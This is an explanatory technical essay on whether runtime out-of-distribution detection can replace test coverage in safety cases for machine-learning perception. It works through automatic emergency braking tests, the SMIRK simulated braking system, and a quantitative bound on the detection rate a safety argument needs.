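# Out-of-distribution detection as a substitute for test coverage in safety arguments

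## What the argument claims and why it is made

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning system runs, that an input does not resemble its model's training data. Researchers developed many of the methods on image classifiers. Safety engineers working on cars, aircraft and robots have since used them as part of the argument that a product is safe. A developer who cannot test every hazardous input may instead argue that a runtime component will flag the untested ones, and that the system will then slow down, stop or hand over control to a person.

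Pedestrian braking at night shows why the argument is made. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars. The institute's standard test uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like the one on roadworkers' outfits, the CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided a collision in every trial but one.

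Nobody has established why the two systems failed, and the published results don't describe the clothing in their training data. The CR-V also failed to slow for a dummy in plain black on an unlit road with low beams, so clothing is not the only factor. Still, a good rating earned with a dummy in one outfit was poor evidence of how a system would respond to a different outfit.

Results like these matter for the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers call this environment the operational design domain (ODD), and it specifies conditions such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The developer of a braking system could make a coverage claim, that testing has covered the hazardous inputs the system will meet within the ODD. Or the developer could make a detection claim,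 that the system will detect at runtime the inputs testing did not cover, and handle them safely. Under the detection claim, the developer does not need to have tested reflective strips, as long as the strips look unfamiliar enough to raise an alarm and the car brakes in response.

### Why a finite test set falls short

Suppose there are a thousand different rare conditions, and each appears in one street scene per million. Together they account for about one scene in a thousand, so a fleet of cars will encounter them constantly. A test set of 10,000 randomly chosen scenes will contain about ten of the thousand conditions, and a test set ten times larger will contain about 95. These figures are invented, but any long tail of rare conditions behaves this way. Even when a condition does appear in the test set, one appearance is weak evidence that the model handles it reliably.

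The braking results give developers little reason to expect that they can infer performance in untested conditions from the tested conditions on either side. With the dummy in white, the CR-V did better under 10 lux of street lighting than under 20. On an unlit road and at 10 lux, the CX-5 slowed much more for a reflective jacket than for black clothing, but at 20 lux it slowed more for black clothing. If more light can make performance worse, a pass at two light levels does not guarantee a pass at a level between them. Four outfits and three light levels already make twelve combinations, without varying the rain, the pedestrian's height or the direction of approach.

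*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) concludes that developers can neither fully specify an open environment at design time nor test it exhaustively. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that validating a complete operational design domain is impossible, because camera images have so many dimensions.

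Recall notices supply real examples. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Waymo's driving software could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle that sat at a persistent angle to the vehicle pulling it. Towing is common, but that geometry was rare. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how an empty robotaxi from another company, Zoox, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke in June 2026, then braked hard and stopped. Zoox found no other event of the kind in its records. The remedy was an update that improved the software's existing ability to detect smoke. Smoke was therefore already on the developer's list of conditions, but a listed condition can still include variants that nobody tested.

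*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) explicitly moves from coverage to detection. Developers can seldom guarantee that a component will operate only within its intended scope, so they add measures that detect when it has left that scope and include the probability of detection in the safety calculation. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, rely on out-of-distribution detection this way in their safety case for a simulated pedestrian-braking system. Developers then need evidence about the detector instead of evidence about each hazardous input.

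### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution when it resembles what another round of the same data collection would have produced, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not. The definition depends on what "resembles" means, and researchers have interpreted it differently.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, gives a strict definition of OOD. One distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the other has practically none. A photograph of a car is OOD relative to a collection of labelled animal pictures. By this definition, a traffic sign that appears in three of a million training images is rare but not OOD, even though the model may have failed to learn it.

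In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubt that anyone can draw the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data objectively. They brightened the test images for a classifier of small photographs step by step, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images left the distribution, since the model still classified four in five correctly after the first. Researchers usually avoid the question by treating the held-out test images as in-distribution and some other collection as out-of-distribution, then measuring how well a detector tells the two apart, so the score depends on which collection they choose.

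Two kinds of change can make an input unfamiliar. In a covariate shift, the input's appearance changes but the correct answer does not, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. Formally, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y|x)$, the distribution of correct labels for a given input, stays the same. In a semantic shift, the input contains new kinds of content. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the model has no category for dogs, so any answer it gives will be wrong.

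Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for familiar categories with unusual attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained on summer data. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reserves "semantic shift" for new classes. Under its definitions, the pedestrian in a winter coat is a covariate shift, because the detector already has a pedestrian class.

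*COOkeD* (2025) gives the aim of OOD detection as finding semantic shift specifically, and treats covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier ought to handle them. Zhang and colleagues follow the same rule. Their "full-spectrum" tests include altered images of known categories in the in-distribution set, so an alarm on one of them counts as a false alarm. Under this rule, a pedestrian in reflective strips is in-distribution, and a detector that raises no alarm for her is correct. The rule makes sense for research on classifiers that should generalise, but a safety engineer who uses the resulting scores has to know that they may leave out, or even penalise, alarms that the braking system needed.

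Researchers also classify novel inputs as near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. For a classifier whose ten categories include aeroplanes, birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits and texture patterns as far. With a thousand categories, they could no longer sort by meaning, so they sorted the comparison datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, using "near" to mean hard to detect. Much of the novelty a car meets on the road is probably near in the original sense of resembling the training data, since a street with one strange object in it otherwise looks like an ordinary street.

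### Where the inputs fall

Resemblance to the training data is one thing and correctness another. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. The scope belongs to one particular trained model. Train a second network on the same data and its scope will probably differ, although the training distribution has not changed. Nobody can write the scope out in full, since that would take the true answer for every possible input, but a developer with labelled test data can check whether a monitor (any runtime check on a model's conditions, inputs, internal states or outputs) flags the model's mistakes.

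*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives a competing definition, in which an input is in scope if the model's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its output depends. An input that the model gets right by luck is in scope under Guérin and colleagues' definition but not under this newer one.

The ODD, the training distribution and the model scope can be laid over one another to form a map. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) draw this map for aircraft landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and Hodge and colleagues illustrate a similar one with a traffic-sign reader for European roads.

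Everything beyond the outer border is outside the ODD, such as a Chinese traffic sign, and the system was never meant to handle it. Developers can often enforce this border with ordinary sensors and explicit rules about position, speed or weather. Dario and colleagues, for example, check an aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach path.

A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is still inside the ODD. The system should handle it, and no rule about location or weather will exclude it. The detection claim fits this case best, because the sign is a legitimate input with little training data and may well look unusual.

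A model can also misjudge inputs that its training data cover well. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model that failed to learn a particular sign because its developers had tuned training for the best overall score. Dario and colleagues call such cases in-distribution errors. These inputs resemble the training data, so a detector that measures only that resemblance has no basis for raising an alarm, however well it works.

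The model also gets some unfamiliar inputs right, such as most of the slightly brightened photographs. Raising an alarm on these inputs reduces availability without improving safety.

Training data can fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues depict the training distribution as lying inside the ODD, as safety authorities recommend, but when they checked 12,212 training images for runway detection against the approach path in their ODD, only about 64% complied. They had to discard the rest. A detector trained on the full set would have classified many conditions outside the ODD as in-distribution.

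### Rates, and a trap in FPR95

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. For example, a model might handle 1,000 familiar camera images correctly and fail on 200 that contain something new. If the detector flags 140 of the 200 novel images, its detection rate is 70% and its miss rate is 30%. If it also flags 50 of the 1,000 familiar ones, its false alarm rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold catches more novel images but also raises more false alarms.

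In this example, the model gets every familiar image right. This is seldom true in benchmarks, which typically count an alarm on any in-distribution input as false, even if the model would have misjudged that input. For safety purposes, the false alarm rate should cover only inputs the model would have handled correctly.

A detection rate also depends on the mix of inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* gives the example of a component intended for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope cases are cars that have left the country, and a location check catches 99% of those, the overall detection rate with no other detection in place is 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%. If border crossings made up only a tenth of out-of-scope cases, the same check would catch 9.9% of the total.

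Research papers mostly report two other numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar images score 1, 2 and 4, and two novel ones score 3 and 5, the novel image scores higher in five of the six possible novel-familiar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

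AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but is a weakness in a safety case, because a deployed detector has to run at some threshold. For example, one detector might score 90% of novel inputs above every familiar input and the other 10% below every familiar input. A second might score every novel input above 90% of the familiar inputs and below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a 5% false alarm rate, the first misses 10% of the novel inputs and the second misses all of them.

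FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does fix a threshold, but the term is easy to misread. A safety engineer will expect a positive to be an alarm and a false positive to be a needless one. Much of the OOD literature counts in-distribution inputs as the positives instead. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, did so, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. As *In or Out?* (2023) explains, FPR95 is then the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, which makes it a miss rate.

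Other work runs the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, which turns FPR95 into the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points to studies that cite one another and switch between the two versions without explanation. For the 1,200 images above, an FPR95 of 30% could mean either of these:

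| Inputs counted as positive | Novel images missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 1,000 familiar images |
|---|---:|---:|
| In-distribution | 60 | 50 |
| Out-of-distribution | 10 | 300 |

The two versions also differ in whether a developer can set the threshold in advance. The developer already has familiar data, so can choose a threshold that accepts 95% of them. Choosing one that catches 95% of novel inputs requires a representative sample of novel inputs, and the developer turned to the detection claim because no such sample was available. AUROC, however, is the same whichever group counts as positive, provided the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

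### The case for detecting at runtime

The best argument for the detection claim is that describing a training set is a finite task, while listing everything that might go wrong on a public road is not. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often cannot anticipate what will be out-of-distribution, and that a boundary around the in-distribution data can expose anomalies without prior knowledge of them. A single detector fitted only to ordinary driving might therefore raise an alarm at thick smoke, a towed truck sitting askew and a dog, even if nobody had listed them in advance.

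The detector's task also looks easier than the model's. It only has to establish that a scene is unlike those in the model's training data, whereas the model has to identify what is in the road, and a car can brake before the obstacle has been identified. Engineers can later examine the scenes that caused alarms and add them to the training data, as Hodge and colleagues recommend. This extends the list of known hazards, although the safety argument does not depend on that list being complete.

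Runtime safeguards are also an old idea. Engineers who design for fault tolerance assume that some faults will survive development, so they add mechanisms to keep those faults from causing accidents. Borg and colleagues list sanity checks, condition monitoring and heartbeat signals among the established safety patterns for systems without AI. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile industrial robot that must not hit people. A monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle that a laser senses, and it works without any information about the software that plans the route. A developer who puts a detector beside a neural network can fairly claim to follow that tradition.

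The tradition supports the architecture more than it supports any particular detector. The robot's monitor checks a rule that engineers wrote, using a measurement that bears directly on the danger. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every object its laser sensed would be of little use. Dario and colleagues add that tasks like this often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network that could serve as an independent check, so engineers have turned to monitors that learn statistical patterns from data. Confidence in the laser check comes from physics and a known braking distance. A learned detector has no equivalent of the braking distance, and its miss rate on inputs that nobody has seen has to be determined empirically.

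## Writing out the premises of the argument

The detection claim sounds like one statement, but it combines several that can be true or false independently, and each needs its own evidence. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Untested inputs that would cause harm are unfamiliar in the sense that the detector measures.
2. The detector flags these inputs at a known rate.
3. Testing covers the harmful inputs that the detector does not flag.
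4. After an alarm, the fallback (whatever the system does next, such as braking or handing over to a person) is safe and takes effect in time.
5. False alarms are rare enough for the detector to stay switched on.

If all five premises hold, inputs that nobody tested should rarely lead to harm. The argument covers only failures that start with an input. Dario and colleagues point out that some failures of machine-learning components come from faults with no counterpart in the input data, and a developer has to deal with those separately.

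### How the conclusion fails without each premise

A harmful input can be unfamiliar in a way that the detector does not measure. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from ISO 21448, the automotive standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has malfunctioned. In the example, a recognition algorithm ignores a skateboarder, who is moving faster than the pedestrians in its training data. A detector that scored one camera image at a time would give the skateboarder a low score, because a still image does not show the unfamiliar speed and the skateboarder looks much like someone standing in the road. Even if the detector flagged every unfamiliar image, the car would still hit the skateboarder.

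The detection rate can also be wrong, because it depends on the mix of inputs. A developer might measure a rate of 98% on images of furniture, fallen branches and loose tyres, when most novel inputs on the road are smoke and spray, of which the detector flags 40%. A lack of alarms in service would not reveal the mistake. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems' assumptions at runtime, argues more generally that detecting no violations proves nothing unless someone has separately established that the monitor is complete.

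Even if the detector's measured rate is correct, it misses some of the inputs it should flag. If it flags 90% of pedestrians covered in snow, the 10% it misses are probably those with a light dusting, who look most like the people in the training data. If the developer collected every test image in summer, no test covers these pedestrians, and if the model misses them too, nothing prevents a collision. The premise about testing is therefore still a coverage claim, though a smaller one than the claim the argument was supposed to replace. The developer has to defend it, but this is easier than defending the original claim because a held-out test set is most informative about inputs that resemble the training data.

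The fallback may also be unsafe or too slow. A car at 70 km/h covers about 19 metres per second. If the detector flags an object 40 metres ahead and the system hands over to the driver, the driver has about two seconds to react, and a driver who needs three seconds will hit the object. Braking hard avoids that delay, but the car behind can then run into the braking car. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* says a deployment argument must establish, among other things, the detection latency and that a correct fallback is available. It also warns against assuming that stopping or asking for approval is always safe.

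A detector can pass all of these tests and still end up disabled. At ten images per second, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms per hour of ordinary driving. If the car brakes each time, drivers will switch the function off, or the developer will raise the threshold until the complaints stop. Either way, the detection rate in the safety case would no longer apply to the cars on the road.

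### SMIRK's architecture and its argument

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian emergency braking system, because researchers had no machine-learning system with a public safety case to study. They published the code, the data and the full argument, so readers can check each premise. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, still uses SMIRK as its example of a safety case combined with out-of-distribution monitoring.

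The ODD is deliberately small. SMIRK drives on a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

SMIRK decides in stages whether to brake. A radar tracks objects ahead, and when one is less than four seconds from a collision, the system sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector, a YOLOv5 neural network. If the network finds no pedestrian, the car does not brake. Otherwise, the image goes to an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then rebuilds images, and tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK calculates the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, and rejects the image as out-of-distribution if this reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. If the image is accepted and the detection passes a few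 hand-written plausibility checks, such as that the pedestrian is not in midair, the car brakes at full power.

The autoencoder therefore runs only after YOLOv5 has reported a pedestrian, and it can only cancel the braking. It can prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian, but it cannot help a pedestrian whom YOLOv5 has missed, because it never receives the image. Two real cars failed to slow for the dummy in reflective strips. Even if YOLOv5 recognised a person dressed like that, the autoencoder might reject the clothing as unfamiliar and cancel the braking.

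This design came from a hazard analysis in which Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than ghost braking, but usually controllable because the driver can brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. They wrote one requirement for each hazard. SMIRK must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data. They therefore make the detection claim only for ghost braking.

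The written argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. Its top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. Performance and robustness tests support the part about missed pedestrians. The solution cited for the part about ghost braking is the architecture containing the autoencoder. A later branch, about operation, contains the claims that SMIRK sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs and outputs and that it responds to them acceptably. Both claims rest on the same architecture. The acceptable response is not to brake and to leave the driver in control.

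### The data and the design choices

Every image comes from a simulator with a fixed catalogue of objects. Eight human figures appear in 616 scenarios each, 4,928 in total, which vary in walking speed, direction and distance. The out-of-distribution examples are five geometric shapes in 20 scenarios each, 100 in total. A shape always crosses the road at a right angle and at 4 metres per second. Only its starting side and its distance from the car, between 10 and 100 metres, change. Borg and colleagues divided the figures and shapes among three data sets:

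| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Cylinders made up only 0.23% of the development images, but the team found them essential for teaching YOLOv5 to distinguish people from shapes. One of the five shapes described as unfamiliar had therefore already appeared in development, and the other four are plain solids from the same catalogue.

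The developers also relied on knowing how many outliers the validation set contained. They set the threshold at 0.004 because it rejected roughly that many validation images. On a real road, nobody knows how many outliers to expect.

Choosing which pixels to score took several attempts. At first the autoencoder received the whole camera image. This looked promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a shape on the road affected the overall error too little for the system to reject it. The final version scores only the area around the detected object, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. The meaning of "unfamiliar" therefore changed during development, and a detector that works for one kind of novelty may miss another almost entirely.

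At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably separate cylinders from people, which Borg and colleagues attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. They switched the check off for objects within 10 metres, a distance that a car at 70 km/h covers in about half a second. They also adopted the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the autoencoder rejects an object in one image, SMIRK ignores that object from then on. The rule relies on the operational design domain allowing only one object to appear at a time.

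### What the tests found

The team first ran YOLOv5 alone and then added the autoencoder:

| Data set | Outcome (number of images) | YOLOv5 alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Internal test | False positives within 80 m | 444 | 13 |
| Internal test | Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | False positives within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Verification | Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |

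(One of the paper's tables prints 2,972 in the last cell. That is the total within 80 metres, and the counts of recognised pedestrians fit 2,927.)

The autoencoder rejected every shape that YOLOv5 had mistaken for a pedestrian. Most of the remaining false positives were real people with inaccurate bounding boxes, and braking for them would have been correct. The requirement allows false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. YOLOv5 alone exceeded this limit on both data sets, with 0.42% and 0.21%, so the safety case would fail without the autoencoder, which reduced the rates to 0.012% and 0.015%.

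The last row shows the autoencoder's drawback, which is the extra misses. These are false alarms in the strict sense, because YOLOv5 had recognised the pedestrians correctly before the autoencoder rejected them. This happened to 21 of 134,948 correct detections (0.016%) on the internal test data and to 2,762 of 198,457 (1.4%) on the verification data, which is about ninety times the rate. Of the 2,762 rejections, 13 were of the businesswoman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the construction worker.

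SMIRK's ODD explicitly includes road workers, but this one was not among the three people in the development data. The autoencoder measured unfamiliarity, as intended, and rejected a person the car was supposed to protect.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements on the verification data, including a limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. On average, it missed 3.2%. They also checked the child separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK missed 0.81%. SMIRK does much worse on the worker. All the pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about as many images within 50 metres as the child, who appears in 30,731. All the added misses were within that range. On this estimate, SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of the images, which is over the 7% limit. A separate requirement is that the system must identify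 pedestrians whatever their appearance.

These misses came in runs, and the number of five-image sequences with at least two misses rose from 201 to 3,499. Isolated misses might not matter much, since the camera takes ten images a second. Under the permanent-rejection rule, a single rejected image makes SMIRK ignore the worker for the rest of the encounter. The published results are counts of images, so they do not show how many encounters this would affect.

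The team also tested the complete system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but it hit the pedestrian in two where the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. It never braked in 13 scenarios with shapes. The construction worker appeared in four of the pedestrian scenarios, and four successes are weak evidence about a problem that affects roughly one image in twelve at close and medium range.

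### Which premises hold inside SMIRK's ODD

For ghost braking, the tests support the premises about unfamiliarity and detection rate, but only for four shapes in one simulator. The shapes that fooled YOLOv5 were unfamiliar to the autoencoder, which rejected all of them at distances of 10 metres or more. No comparable evidence supports a claim about detecting missed pedestrians, because the autoencoder is not used to find them.

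SMIRK relies on testing for those, which its small ODD makes easier. Only objects placed by a script appear on the simulated road, so a systematic grid of eight figures, several speeds and many distances comes close to real coverage. This is the best-supported premise in the safety case, but the verification data contained only three new people, and one of them exposed a serious weakness.

The fallback is fast enough in the simulator, where processing an image took a median of 22 milliseconds and at most 51.6, within the 100 that the requirement allows. Whether it is safe depends on what the autoencoder has rejected. Leaving the driver in control is sensible if the object is a cube that YOLOv5 took for a person, but amounts to the missed-pedestrian hazard if the object is a construction worker. In that second case, the safety argument depends on the driver paying attention, but no drivers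 took part in the tests, and SMIRK has no interface for telling the driver that it has rejected something.

The premise about false alarms holds for most of the figures but fails for the worker. A false alarm in SMIRK removes the protection when a pedestrian needs it, whereas in many systems it is a nuisance that tempts people to switch the detector off. Within 80 metres of the car, the detector rejected nine pedestrians in the verification data for every false positive it removed. That ratio would be different in use, because 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian and most images from a country road would not.

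### What would not carry over to open roads

The link between unfamiliarity and harm would weaken first. SMIRK's shapes happened to be both unfamiliar and misjudged, but the two coincide less often on a real street. Unfamiliarity also becomes harder to measure. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's detector, found that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs became more similar as his experiments moved from small pictures to realistic driving images.

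The measured detection rate would not transfer either. Borg and colleagues say that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of negative examples, meaning images of things that are not pedestrians. Their scenes hardly vary apart from drifting clouds, and they say that how to specify negative examples for simulated data is an open question. They also gave all the shapes the same simple radar signature, and say that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results of the system tests.

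Each scenario in SMIRK's data contains only one pedestrian, so test coverage would be lower for scenes with more. Gu and colleagues judged the data insufficiently representative of what a car meets at a city junction for this reason, and added 104 crossing patterns with up to three people coming from each side. This fills one gap, but the patterns still vary only in how people are grouped, which way they walk and when they start.

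Permanent rejection would be dangerous in traffic. Someone could step out from behind a box that SMIRK had already rejected, and if the tracking software treated the two as one object, the car would not brake for the person. Refusing to brake for unfamiliar objects is also the wrong response to a deer or a fallen tree. SMIRK is designed for a car that has other systems for such cases, including one for large animals, but the safety case does not cover how the systems would work together.

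A production car may not match the simulator's timing. Yuhas and Easwaran note in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* that the detector and the model it monitors both make heavy use of the car's embedded hardware. For each, designers have to balance task performance against speed and other demands, and both choices affect the vehicle's safety.

False alarms are likely to become more common where people vary more than the eight catalogue figures do. In one of Henriksson's experiments on street images, halving a network's error from 0.12 to 0.06 meant discarding about a quarter of its output, even on images from the training set. He adds that any detector with adjustable settings must be retuned for each new version of the network. An update to the pedestrian detector could therefore invalidate both the detection rate and the false alarm rate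 in the safety case.

### The authors' own limits

The title *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is broader than the paper's claim. Borg and colleagues say they have demonstrated how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe given its ODD. They have not systematically analysed how the safety case would apply to a real vehicle, but they expect the requirements to carry over and the work on data and deployment to change the most. They also leave open how the case would change if it included a car's other driver-assistance systems.

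RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK's code, further limits the safety case to the new problems that machine learning introduces. The safety case assumes that the rest of the development satisfies ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for electrical and electronic faults, and it provides no assurance for external tools. RISE also forbids using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise threatens the validity of their work. Henriksson, whose thesis includes SMIRK among its six studies, writes that there are still too few experiments to support a general conclusion, and recommends that manufacturers evaluate such detectors on large fleets of vehicles.

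## Calculating the detection rate the argument needs

The required detection rate depends on how often the system meets inputs that testing did not cover, how often the model fails on inputs that testing did cover, and how much risk is acceptable. A rate of 90% can therefore be more than one system needs and far too low for another. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, combined these quantities into one formula in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*.

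Engineers start with the highest acceptable probability that the component will give a dangerously wrong output without a warning. They can derive this target from the one for the whole safety function, for example with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole.

### The bound and its terms

The formula needs four quantities:

- $p$, the failure rate in scope: the share of in-scope inputs on which the model gives a dangerously wrong output
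- $q$, the share of all inputs that are out of scope
- $s$, the share of in-scope failures that a monitor flags
- $d$, the share of out-of-scope inputs that a detector flags

"Scope" here means the operational design domain, not the model scope, which contains only the inputs that a model gets right. A model can therefore fail in scope, and $p$ measures how often it does. But $p$ comes from a test set, so it describes only the conditions that the test set represents. A developer making the detection claim has to count inputs from any other conditions as out of scope, even if the system is meant to handle them. Kläs and colleagues do this in their example of a system for German roads, where they count a redesigned German stop sign as out of scope, along with a car that crosses into France.

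An unflagged in-scope failure occurs when an input is in scope (probability $1-q$), the model fails on it ($p$), and the monitor misses the failure ($1-s$). The probability of all three is $p(1-q)(1-s)$. This product is valid even if the events are dependent, because $p$ is the failure rate among in-scope inputs and $s$ is the detection rate among in-scope failures.

For an out-of-scope input to do so, the input must be out of scope ($q$), the detector must miss it ($1-d$), and the model must fail. Nobody knows how often the model fails on such inputs, since there are infinitely many of them and no representative way to test them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume that it fails every time, which leaves $q(1-d)$. Adding the two gives an upper bound:

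$$P(\text{unsafe and unflagged}) \le p(1-q)(1-s) + q(1-d)$$

(Their own version omits a factor of $1-q$ from the credit for in-scope detection. In their example this changes the total by about 0.0000003.)

The assumption of certain failure is pessimistic. When Dario and colleagues degraded their runway images with fog, blur, noise or extra brightness, their model failed on between 24% and 82% of them, depending on the type and severity. Multiplying $q(1-d)$ by 0.24, or more cautiously by 0.82, would be valid only if the inputs the detector misses are no harder for the model than the ones it catches. But the detector may miss the same inputs that the model fails on. Assuming certain failure keeps the bound valid however much the two overlap.

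All four quantities must refer to the same unit. If the unit is an image of a stop sign, $q$ is the share of such images that are out of scope, not the share of driving time that a car spends abroad. The formula also counts every flagged failure as safe, so it relies on the fallback working.

The formula does not include false alarms. A monitor that flagged every input would reduce the bound to zero but make the system useless, so developers have to limit false alarms separately. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, which together caught 48% of the model's errors on the undegraded test images but also flagged 39% of the images the model got right. The team concluded that this level of availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

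### The stop-sign example

Kläs and colleagues apply the formula to a car that must stop at stop signs on public streets in Germany. A component examines each image and reports whether it contains a stop sign. The dangerous failure is missing a sign without marking the answer as doubtful. This can happen only on images that contain a stop sign, so the test set needs no others. The target is 0.002, and the statistical estimates must hold with a confidence of 0.9999.

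If the car never leaves the scope and has no monitor, the allowed failure rate is 0.002. That would be 200 misses in 100,000 test images, but the developer has to observe fewer than 149, because a model whose true rate is slightly too high could produce fewer than 200 by luck. The stricter limit makes a lucky pass very unlikely.

Next, they set $q$ at 0.0005. With no detector, all out-of-distribution inputs count as failures and use up a quarter of the 0.002 target. The failure rate allowed in testing falls to (0.002 − 0.0005)/0.9995, or about 0.0015.

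The developer then adds a monitor for in-scope failures, such as one that estimates the model's uncertainty. At a failure rate of about 0.002, a test on 100,000 images produces about 200 failures. If the monitor detects 85 of them, the observed detection rate is 42.5%, but with so few failures the developer can claim only 30% at the required confidence. With $s$ = 0.30, the allowed failure rate rises to 0.0015/(0.9995 × 0.70), or about 0.0021.

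The last addition, the GPS location check described earlier, catches nearly all the cases abroad. These are half of the out-of-scope total, so $d$ is 0.495. The out-of-scope inputs now use up only about 0.00025 of the target, and the allowed failure rate rises to about 0.0025.

| What the calculation includes | Failure rate allowed in testing | Same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testing only, no out-of-scope use | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
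| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Detection of in-scope failures as well | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check as well | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of mislabelled test images. Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a dangerous failure, so an error rate of one label in a thousand lowers every allowance by 0.001. This cancels the entire gain from the two runtime measures, so a developer might do better to check the labels than to improve the detector.

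Out-of-scope detection matters little here because so few inputs are out of scope. Even a perfect detector would raise the allowed failure rate only from 0.0025 to 0.0029. The example shows how to include detection in a safety calculation, but it does not depend on a high detection rate.

### Why the GPS check gets a number and learned detectors do not

Kläs and colleagues also consider detectors that compare operational inputs with test inputs. They recommend using them but consider it questionable to count them in a quantitative argument, because such a detector performs one-class classification, meaning that its developers have representative examples from inside the scope but none from outside. Those examples let the developers measure the false alarm rate. The developers can also rank detectors on chosen collections of unfamiliar data, but the ranking does not give an absolute detection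 rate for whatever the system will meet in operation. Kläs and colleagues therefore treat learned detectors as a last line of defence, which will catch at least some of the problems nobody considered.

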